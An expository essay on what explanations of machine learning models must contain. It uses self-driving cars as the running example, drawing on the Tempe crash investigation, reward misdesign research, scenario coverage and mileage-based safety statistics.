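# Deciding what an explanation of a machine learning model must contain

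## What an explanation of a model is, and what decides its content

An explanation of a machine learning model is information, given to a person in terms that person understands, about how the model works or why it produced a particular output. It can be one sentence ("the bank refused the loan because the applicant already has three"), a proof that the model always has some property, or an account of every calculation the model performs. Passengers, engineers, doctors and regulators need different things from an explanation, and nobody has a formula that gives the right content for a given case. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contains an early list of considerations that narrow the choice.

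A machine learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule that nobody wrote by hand. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper for the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that data mostly determine the behaviour of a machine learning component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of ordinary software. Most commonly, developers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect examples, such as camera images that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to minimise a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on those examples. The developers can read the resulting numbers, but these help little in explaining a particular output, such as why a car using the model braked for a plastic bag.

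Explanations differ in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, add a middle level, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's decisions. A passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car has just braked needs a local explanation. An engineer who suspects that the car brakes late for cyclists at night needs a cohort explanation, because a single braking event cannot confirm a pattern.

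### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fail by being false or by leaving things out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls the corresponding qualities soundness and completeness, terms taken from formal logic. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can generate is true, and complete if it can generate every true statement. An explanation is sound ("nothing but the truth") to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system, and complete ("the whole truth") to the extent that it describes all of that system. Many papers call soundness "faithfulness" or "fidelity", although Sokol and Flach use "fidelity" for both soundness and completeness.

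A small decision tree makes the difference easy to see. A decision tree is a model built from yes-or-no tests, in which each answer leads either to another test or to an output. Here is an invented one that works the brakes of a car in town:

1. Is an obstacle less than 30 metres ahead? If yes, brake. If no, go to test 2.
2. Is the traffic light red? If yes, brake. If no, go to test 3.
3. Is the car going faster than 50 km/h? If yes, brake. If no, keep the current speed.

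The explanation "the car brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres ahead" is fully sound but far from complete, because a passenger who knows only this cannot predict what the car will do at a red light. The passenger might instead be told that "the car brakes for any obstacle ahead, any red light and any speed over 50 km/h, and otherwise keeps its speed". This explanation is complete, because it covers every test in the tree and gives a prediction for every input, but it is partly false, because the car does not brake for an obstacle 80 metres away.

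| Situation | Output of the tree | Prediction from the sound, incomplete sentence | Prediction from the complete, unsound sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 20 m, green light, 30 km/h | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| No obstacle, red light, 30 km/h | Brake | None | Brake |
| Obstacle at 80 m, green light, 30 km/h | Keep speed | None | Brake (wrong) |

Sokol and Flach suggest estimating soundness by comparing the outputs an explanation predicts with the model's outputs, and completeness by counting the share of cases to which the explanation applies. In the table, the incomplete sentence applies to one of the three cases and is right about it, while the unsound sentence applies to all three and is right about two. These figures depend heavily on the choice of cases. Without the distant obstacle, the unsound sentence would be right about every case.

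Agreement between outputs is also slightly weaker than soundness as Kulesza and colleagues defined it. Suppose we tell the passenger that the car counts one danger point each for a near obstacle, a red light and a speed over 50 km/h, and brakes at one point or more. This explanation predicts every output of the tree correctly, but it misdescribes how the tree works, because the tree doesn't add anything up. Their own example of lost soundness is the reverse swap, in which a designer presents a set of rules in place of the weighted sum that the system computes. The points explanation serves the passenger just as well, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to change how the car treats red lights, because the car has no points table to edit.

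### Why the whole truth is rarely usable

A passenger can keep a whole tree of three tests in mind, so its explanation can be sound, complete and easy to read at once. This soon stops being possible as trees grow. In their conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked the audience to follow decision trees by clapping, stomping or raising a hand. The trees grew from three tests to a tangle that filled the slide, and the presenters then asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, consider a tree with hundreds of nodes. They write that a person can understand any small part of it but would struggle to make sense of even one branch with 50 conditions.

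Complete explanations of neural networks are much harder to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that revealing all of a network's parameters and mathematical operations always explains it completely. Their example is ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 300 years to follow a single classification. Under the definition at the start of this section, such a list is hardly an explanation, because it is not in terms that anyone understands. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and interpretable, where "interpretable" means simple enough for the user and in a vocabulary the user finds meaningful.

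Their "completeness" is broader than that of Kulesza and colleagues. It means describing the system accurately, and it increases as the explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, so it includes soundness. The trade-off is therefore between ease of reading and both soundness and completeness in Kulesza and colleagues' narrower sense. A designer who has to simplify still has to decide which of those two to give up. The trade-off clearly forces no choice for the three-test tree, and Gilpin ends a later lecture, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, by asking whether anyone can prove that it exists.

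One way to ease the problem is to require completeness about fewer aspects of the model. Gilpin and colleagues note that an explanation can be complete about a critical characteristic of a model, such as a bias, and still be easier to understand than a full account of every decision. For example, a proof that a car's planner never selects a speed above the legal limit would cover every input, but only with regard to speed. A regulator could use it without knowing anything else about the planner. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe the general aim as "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", rather than understanding every bit of the model for every data point.

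An explanation can then legitimately leave things out, but only up to a point. Gilpin and colleagues think it is unethical to offer users a simplified description to increase their trust if they cannot understand its limitations. They want systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, and they want researchers to judge a method by how it performs along the whole range from most readable to most complete. This seems right, and it means that the short sentence for the passenger is much easier to defend if a fuller account also exists.

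### What makes one task need more than another

"Enough" depends on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose four respects in which tasks may differ in the explanations they need.

Scope comes first in their list. They suggest that global explanations may matter when the goal is scientific understanding or bias detection, and local ones when somebody needs a specific decision justified.

The next factor is any gap in the specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. A gap is something the designers wanted but did not or could not state formally. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness in the problem formalization, and they expect the right type of explanation to depend on where the gap lies and how severe it is. The gap may lie in the inputs, constraints, domains, internal model structure or costs, or people may need to understand the training algorithm. They illustrate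 severity with questions about self-driving cars, ranging from general curiosity to a check of listed scenarios.

The third factor is how much time the reader has to understand the explanation. A nurse at a bedside or an operator in a running plant has to understand it quickly, while a scientist or someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

The last factor is the reader's expertise. Experience affects how people group information into units, which psychologists call cognitive chunks. A clinician, for instance, may already think of autism and ADHD as developmental diseases, so an explanation can use that category as a single item. Expertise also affects what readers prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may care more narrowly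 about whether the decisions are ethical.

If these factors are the right ones, tasks from unrelated fields can have similar needs. The authors compare preventing medical errors at the bedside with detecting inappropriate language on social media. Both tasks require a decision about one case, a patient or a post, in a fairly short time. A biologist looking for the main characteristics of a large molecular data set works in a field closer to medicine, but has a more abstract goal and perhaps days to reach it.

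This list of four factors is best treated as a set of questions worth asking, because the 2017 paper reports no tests of them. The paper calls the factors hypotheses and the list "non-exhaustive". It also describes how researchers might discover the factors from data. They would build a matrix with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, record in each cell how well the method helped people do the task, and use statistical methods to look for hidden dimensions that account for the pattern. Each cell would require an evaluation in a real application, which is expensive. The four factors are guesses about what those dimensions would turn out to be, and researchers can test them more cheaply by varying one factor at a time in simplified tasks with human participants.

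### Two meanings of "domain" and of "cost"

Two words in that list invite misreading, because later writers on explanation use them for something else.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "domains" and "costs" to name parts of a problem that designers may have specified badly, but they define neither word. "Domain" most naturally means the range of conditions for which the designers intend the system. For an automated vehicle, this is the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. "Costs" most naturally means the objective that the system minimises, since "cost function" is a common name for a loss function. Another part of the paper supports this reading by describing systems that optimise a proxy for the real goal, such as a clinical system tuned to control cholesterol without regard to whether patients will keep to the treatment.

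Kovalerchuk and colleagues, by contrast, use "domain" for the field of application. They hold that healthcare problems, such as predicting the risk of death, have stricter requirements for explanation than placing advertisements. "Cost" can also mean the resources that explaining takes. Sokol and Flach ask developers to state the time, memory and computing power that an explanation method uses, and Kulesza and colleagues also count the reader's time and attention.

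Both senses of "domain" and both senses of "cost" matter in practice. Suppose an automated car skids in snow. If nobody stated how much snow the car should be able to handle, the operational design domain has a gap. If training rewarded punctual arrival and ignored grip, the objective has a gap. The car's application domain, carrying people on public roads, is a reason to demand a better explanation than an advertising system would need. The week an engineer spends reconstructing the skid is a cost of explaining. Using the separate terms "operational design domain", "objective", "application domain" and "cost" avoids most of the confusion.

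### The order of the decisions

These considerations are easier to handle in sequence, because some of the answers depend on others. It makes sense to identify what is missing from the specification first, then decide what the explanation has to cover, and only then estimate the resources it will take. The following order is a working convenience, not an experimental finding.

1. Find the gap in the specification. If the designers stated everything they wanted and can check it directly, there may be little left for an explanation to do.
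2. Decide how complete the explanation must be for its reader to see the effects of that gap, given the reader's expertise and time.
3. Check what the application domain requires. The law or the stakes may call for more than the reader would have asked for.
4. See what the model's structure makes possible. A small tree permits explanations that a large neural network does not, and the answer may be a reason to choose a different model.
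5. Count the cost of producing the explanation and of reading it.
6. Test the explanation on the people it is for, using the task they have to do. If they cannot do it, go back to the second step.

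## Finding what the specification leaves out

The content of an explanation depends first on what it is meant to reveal. If a self-driving car's specification has a gap, an explanation should show the reader the consequences. An explanation that omits them is of little help, even if it is sound and covers everything else about the car.

### Why a gap calls for an explanation

Developers train a model to improve a stated score and test its outputs against stated criteria. If they want a self-driving car to leave cyclists plenty of room, but no formula or test mentions cyclists, neither training nor testing can reveal a failure to do so. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a fundamental barrier to optimisation and evaluation, and they base their case for explanation on it. A person who can follow the model's reasoning can compare it with what they want, including the parts nobody managed to write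 down.

The argument implies that the need for explanation shrinks as specifications improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers in fairness and privacy have formalised some of their criteria, and that rigorous work in those fields then flourished without interpretable models. Safe driving is harder to formalise because nobody can list every scenario in which a car may fail.

A gap in the specification produces a bias whose size nobody has measured, which makes it different from ordinary uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of ordinary uncertainty is a missile's location estimated from several sources. Engineers can calculate how uncertain the estimate is and reason formally about it. They can do the same for errors that come from a small data set or limited sensors.

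Suppose a car's sensors place a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, give or take two metres. The planner can allow for the worst case by braking as if the distance were 38 metres. But if the planner is also built on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, no margin of error in the system accounts for the chance that this assumption is wrong. Better sensors would reduce the two-metre error but wouldn't change the assumption.

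Precise objectives do not always remove the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, can compete in ways nobody fully understands, so people may have to decide case by case. A car that should arrive quickly and brake gently raises the same difficulty, even if its designers can measure both.

### When no explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use well enough to trust the system's decisions, even if it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second condition, because the consequences of failure are serious.

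This second exemption is easy to claim too early. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, with human operators in the cars to catch mistakes. A long record of this kind shows that the system and its operator together usually avoid crashes, but it does not validate the system alone.

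### Six places where a gap can lie

Doshi-Velez and Kim give no examples for the six places on their list, so matching them to driving as follows is one possible interpretation.

| Place | Example of a gap in driving | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The designers did not settle how the car should represent a person pushing a bicycle | What the car registered, and which distinctions it could not make |
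| Constraints | A limit on hard braking ignores the benefit of slowing down before an unavoidable impact | Which limits applied, and what the car would have done without them |
| Domain | The designers listed permitted roads and weather, but not the places where people might cross | The conditions the design assumes, and what the car does when they fail |
| Internal model structure | Nobody required the car to remember an object's past positions when its label changes | What each part passes to the next, and what gets lost on the way |
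| Costs | The objective rewards progress and penalises collisions, but nobody worked out how many collisions it tolerates | The trade-offs the objective accepts, in units the reader knows |
| Training algorithm | The car hugs the middle of its lane because the developers rewarded this to speed up learning | Which rewards measured results, which were hints, and how the developers tuned them |

One failure can involve several of these at once, as the Tempe crash did.

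### Inputs and domain: the Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 it was driving itself at about 45 mph along a road lit by street lamps. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk.

The NTSB explains how the system predicted where other road users would go. The system detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of that label, such as travelling along the lane, and predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions.

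Three design decisions turned out to matter:

1. When an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.
2. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as standing still.
3. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system might still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

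It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian. The record of the last six seconds runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | None |
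| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

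The car hit her at 39 mph. She had been crossing the road the whole time, and the sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. But each time the system gave her a new label, it discarded the evidence of her movement, and none of the labels included the goal of crossing the road there.

An explanation of the car's behaviour 2.5 seconds before impact might say that the car did not brake because the system had classified the object as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. That explanation is sound, but it reveals almost nothing about the gaps in the inputs and the domain. To find the gap in the inputs, an investigator needs the set of available labels and the order in which the system applied them. To find the gap in the domain, the investigator needs the list of goals that the system could assign, and where it could assign them. These are facts about the design, so an explanation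 of a single output is unlikely to include them unless someone asks for them.

Uber restricted the car's tests in the Tempe area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed driving at night. These conditions cover the road, the weather and the car, but not what pedestrians might do.

The crash also illustrates the difference between uncertainty and a gap. A system could express uncertainty between "vehicle" and "bicycle" as a probability, and a cautious planner could take it into account. The missing goal could not be handled this way, because a system cannot assign a probability to a possibility that its designers left out.

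Gaps in two other places made things worse. The first was in the constraints. Uber counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the system braked up to the limit. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The design therefore guarded against needless hard braking but did not use full braking to soften an impact it could not prevent. An explanation has to include these limits, because what the car detected does not explain why it did so little in the last second.

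The loss of earlier positions belongs under internal structure. It arose between labelling and prediction, so a check of either part alone could miss it. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, observe that an error from an inconsistency between parts is much harder to diagnose and explain than a single local failure. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, proposes one remedy. Monitors check whether each subsystem's output is reasonable, and another program reconciles their explanations into a tree of arguments. People can then query the tree for the reasons behind a conclusion, or for what would have changed it. She tested the design in simulations, which don't establish that it would work in a real vehicle.

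The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. The agency also listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. The crash is good evidence that gaps like these exist and can matter, but it can't show whether a better explanation would have prevented it.

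### Costs: how many crashes a reward function accepts

Exact numbers can make it hard to notice a gap in the penalties a specification sets. Some driving systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after every step and training pushes it towards the behaviour with the highest expected total. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and somebody has to decide how many points progress earns and how many a collision loses. The consequences of these choices are often far from obvious, even though the numbers may look like a complete statement of what the developers want.

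Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a whole trip. For these nine, they compared a car that drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination with a car that stayed parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

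The other two passed, so Knox and colleagues devised a harder test, which asks how often a car may crash before the reward function ranks driving below staying parked. Let *p* be the probability that a trip succeeds, and 1 − *p* the probability that it ends in a crash halfway. The reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

total for parking = *p* × total for success + (1 − *p*) × total for a crash.

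Solving this for *p* gives the highest risk acceptable under the function. There are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance per collision is (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

An invented reward function gives 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a trip that ends in a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when *p*, the probability of completing a trip, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. On a 10-kilometre route, that is 95 kilometres per collision if the crash happens halfway through the trip. The function therefore gives a higher average score to a car that crashes every 100 kilometres than to one that never leaves its parking space, even though a 90-point penalty sounds severe next to a 10-point reward.

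Knox and colleagues compared the nine published functions with estimates for human drivers in the United States. Even under the most cautious one, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would.

These comparisons are rough. The estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, a figure from separate research on alcohol. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, so it shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads. The publications also date from 2020 or earlier. More importantly, the test measures the highest crash rate a reward function permits, and a car trained with a lenient function may still crash less often than that. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error, and the simpler comparison with a parked car needs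 no statistics on human drivers.

Developers might have a reason to keep penalties light, since a program that starts out driving badly may learn from heavy ones never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a program that drives better, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward function would still express what people want.

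For a gap of this kind, an explanation should translate the objective into consequences that a reader can judge. A regulator can do far more with "prefers driving to parking as long as it crashes no more than once every 95 kilometres" than with "−90 for a collision". The explanation should also state what the objective leaves out. If a function rewards progress and ignores the passenger's comfort, violent acceleration does not lower the car's score. Some omissions are subtler. A car that earns points in proportion to the distance covered scores the same for stopping halfway on every trip as for completing half its trips and cancelling the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

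The reward function may also contain hints about how to drive, which help the training algorithm. Developers often add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, because a program learns slowly if it gets feedback only at the end of a trip. This is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some developers rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. A car trained with the penalty for changing lanes might stay in its lane beside an erratic pedestrian, when moving over would be safer.

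Someone watching that car could not tell whether it stayed put for safety or because of a leftover hint. To find out, they would need to know which rewards measured results and which were there to help learning. Of the ten publications that the researchers studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the hints from the real objective. According to correspondence about eight publications, all eight reward functions were adjusted by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. A reward function tuned this way may work in the situations the developers tried and have unknown effects elsewhere, so an explanation of the training should state what those situations were.

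### Why not simply close the gap?

If the designers know that their software doesn't account for people crossing between junctions, fixing the omission seems better than explaining it. They could specify the missing behaviour and test it.

The Tempe case largely supports this objection. Uber did not need an explanation to discover that people jaywalk. It used motorised dummies to train its operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them. After the crash, Uber added crossing between junctions to a pedestrian's possible goals, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and stopped holding back the brakes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The test by Knox and colleagues also supports the objection, since it exposes a bad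 reward function before there is a trained model to explain.

The objection is right about gaps that someone has noticed and can put into words, but explanation also helps to find gaps that nobody has noticed yet. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. Some of these turned out to contain gender bias. Their developers had not put it there on purpose, and it became apparent only afterwards, so nobody could have written a rule against it in advance.

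Gilpin and colleagues describe an even clearer case from medical imaging, in which a classifier predicted cancer very accurately from scans but had learned to rely on the scanner's resolution. Testing it on more images from the same scanners would probably have confirmed its accuracy. An explanation that identified resolution as the deciding feature would have exposed the problem. The developers could then have specified that resolution must not affect the prediction, and tested for that.

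Some gaps also remain after people know about them. Knox and colleagues consider how a self-driving car's reward function might represent obeying the law. Penalties include fines, time lost in court and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Traffic laws also differ between regions. Money could serve as a common unit for some outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets designers price a small reduction in the risk of death. But the researchers still call passenger experience an underdefined concept, though they are confident that it belongs in the objective. Where designers cannot yet state what they want, somebody has to examine what the car does and why, and judge whether it is acceptable.

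An explanation exposes an unknown gap only if it includes the relevant part of the model and the reader recognises that something is wrong. An engineer who has never thought about jaywalkers could read "a bicycle travelling along the next lane" in an explanation and see no problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one of the ways to make the effects of gaps visible. Searching for unknown gaps requires an explanation that covers much more of the system than answering a narrow question about a known gap does.

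## Deciding how complete the explanation must be

How complete an explanation has to be depends on what its reader wants to find out. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate this with the safety of self-driving cars. One reader may have only a general curiosity about how the cars make decisions. Another may want to check a specific list of scenarios, such as sets of sensor inputs that make the car drive off the road by 10 centimetres. A third, between these two, may want to check whether a car has a general property, such as safe urban driving, without a full list of the situations and standards that matter.

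The most complete explanation possible is a full specification, which would let a reader work out the car's output for every input. Few people would ask for one.

### What would settle each question

Let *f* stand for the driving system, *x* for a situation as the sensors record it, and *f*(*x*) for the path the car takes. *D* is the set of situations that can occur within the operational design domain.

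| Question | What someone must show | In notation | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General curiosity | Why the car did what it did in a few cases | *f*(*x*) for some *x*, with a reason | A sound reason that the reader understands |
| Scenario list | The car behaves acceptably in every listed case | *f*(*x*) is acceptable for each *x* in {*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ} | Running the list |
| General property | The car has the property everywhere it is meant to drive | *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) for all *x* in *D* | A proof, if someone can state *P* and *D* exactly; otherwise statistics, explanation and judgement |
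| Full specification | A readable program always gives the same output as the car | *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for all *x* | A proof that *f* and *g* agree, and a reader who can follow *g* |

Doshi-Velez and Kim's spectrum runs from vague questions to precise ones, but the more precise questions don't always need more complete explanations. The scenario list is the most precise of their three questions, and it needs the least explanation. If the finished list has 500 entries and the pass mark is 10 centimetres, a test engineer can run all 500 and measure where the wheels went, without knowing how the car chose its path. A curious passenger needs more explanation than the engineer does, because the passenger needs at least one reason for the car's choice.

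The general property requires a far more complete explanation than either of the other two, because it covers situations that nobody has written down. Testing can answer most of a precise question, but the explanation has to cover whatever the question leaves unspecified.

A failed test changes this. If the car leaves the road in scenario 212, the engineer needs a local explanation to learn why, and a cohort or global explanation to learn whether the same cause affects situations that are not on the list.

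The 10-centimetre example also has two readings, one much harder than the other. On the easier reading, someone already has a list of inputs and wants to know whether any of them makes the car leave the road, which they can find out by running the model on each one. On the harder reading, someone wants a list of every input that does this. Running the model on a given list isn't enough here, since the answer is a claim about all of *D* and implies that every input not listed is safe.

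### Where scenario lists run out

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. They use "scenario" to mean a sequence of scenes that develops over time, and they call the number of scenarios a car may meet "virtually infinite". The usual response is to narrow the operational design domain, but they know of no method for defining such a domain completely. An engineer who has tested every scenario on a list therefore cannot be sure that the list covers the whole domain.

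*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to measure how much of the range of possible scenarios a set of test drives covers. It describes each stretch of driving by features, such as whether the car turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian is crossing. With *n* independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario. Three features give eight classes, so a database that contains only one class has a coverage of 12.5%. Twenty features give more than a million classes. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, and the method removes these before counting the classes.

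The result identifies the missing classes so that engineers can test them. But it measures coverage only against the features somebody thought of. If "pedestrian crossing away from a junction" is not among them, a test programme can reach 100% and still miss the failure that killed the pedestrian in Tempe. Each class also contains endless variations in speed, distance and light.

Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people may be unable to flag all the undesirable outputs, even when they see them. For example, a car has clearly failed if it leaves the road by 10 centimetres, but people can't judge whether it failed by passing a wobbling cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare until someone decides how much room the cyclist needs.

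### What a general property leaves to explanation

Parts of "safe urban driving" are easy to state exactly. Schallau and colleagues write the rule about speed limits in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In simplified form it is

□ (speed ≤ speed limit at the car's position),

where □ means "at every moment". Anyone with a recording of a drive can check this automatically. Other parts of safe driving, such as being considerate at a busy crossing, resist this treatment, and a person has to judge them.

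Here an explanation can do something that a list of passed tests cannot. Suppose a car has slowed down for pedestrians in 400 tests, all of them near crosswalks. Two invented explanations would both fit this record:

1. The car slows down for anything on course to enter its lane, whatever the label.
2. The car slows down for an object if it recognises a pedestrian and the map shows a crosswalk nearby.

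An engineer cannot determine from the tests which explanation is true, but the difference matters for someone crossing between junctions with a bicycle. An engineer who knows the second explanation is true can predict the failure and add the case to the list.

The explanation must therefore be complete about everything that could make the property fail. A regulator who asks about pedestrians needs to know every condition under which the car does not slow down for one. Soundness matters more for the regulator than for a curious passenger, because the regulator will use the explanation to draw conclusions about untested cases. If the explanation is wrong about the role of the map, every conclusion that depends on the map is wrong too. It makes sense to alternate between explanation and testing, using each explanation to choose the next tests and any surprising results to correct it.

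### How much testing can show on its own

One could also test a self-driving car on the road instead of explaining how it works. If it drives far enough without a fatal crash, perhaps no explanation is needed. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far it would have to drive.

Suppose the car has a probability *F* of failing in any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5%, a clean record over *n* miles is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *F*, at what statisticians call 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

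*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *F* the logarithm of 1 − *F* is almost exactly −*F*, so *n* is about 3/*F*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A thousand randomly drawn simulator trips without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would be far too high for a car.

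In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the best case. If one person dies along the way, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with the human death rate would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. A safer fleet would have to drive even further before that many deaths occurred. Less serious outcomes are much easier to study. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would show that a car does better.

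The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial of the same system. Strictly speaking, a change to the software therefore restarts the count, and Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to drive billions of failure-free miles for every new vehicle or update. The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the car has driven, so miles in sunny suburbs are little evidence about failures on icy hills.

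### The driverless record so far

In 2016, 275 million miles looked out of reach. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that 50 million of those miles were added after the end of March. At that pace, Waymo almost certainly passed 275 million in July.

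The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five urban areas where it has driven most.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures do not yet settle the question about deaths. The first row combines deaths with serious injuries, and the published percentages imply that it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. According to Clubic, Waymo has not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes hardly any driving in snow.

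The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police, but even without that correction, its cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has also studied the cars independently. Clubic reports that the institute's July 2026 study covered 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, however, the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

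Critics object mainly to what people infer from the totals. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers current data collection too poor to monitor a large expansion. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in the same article that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. Others point out that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may largely show the value of automatic emergency braking.

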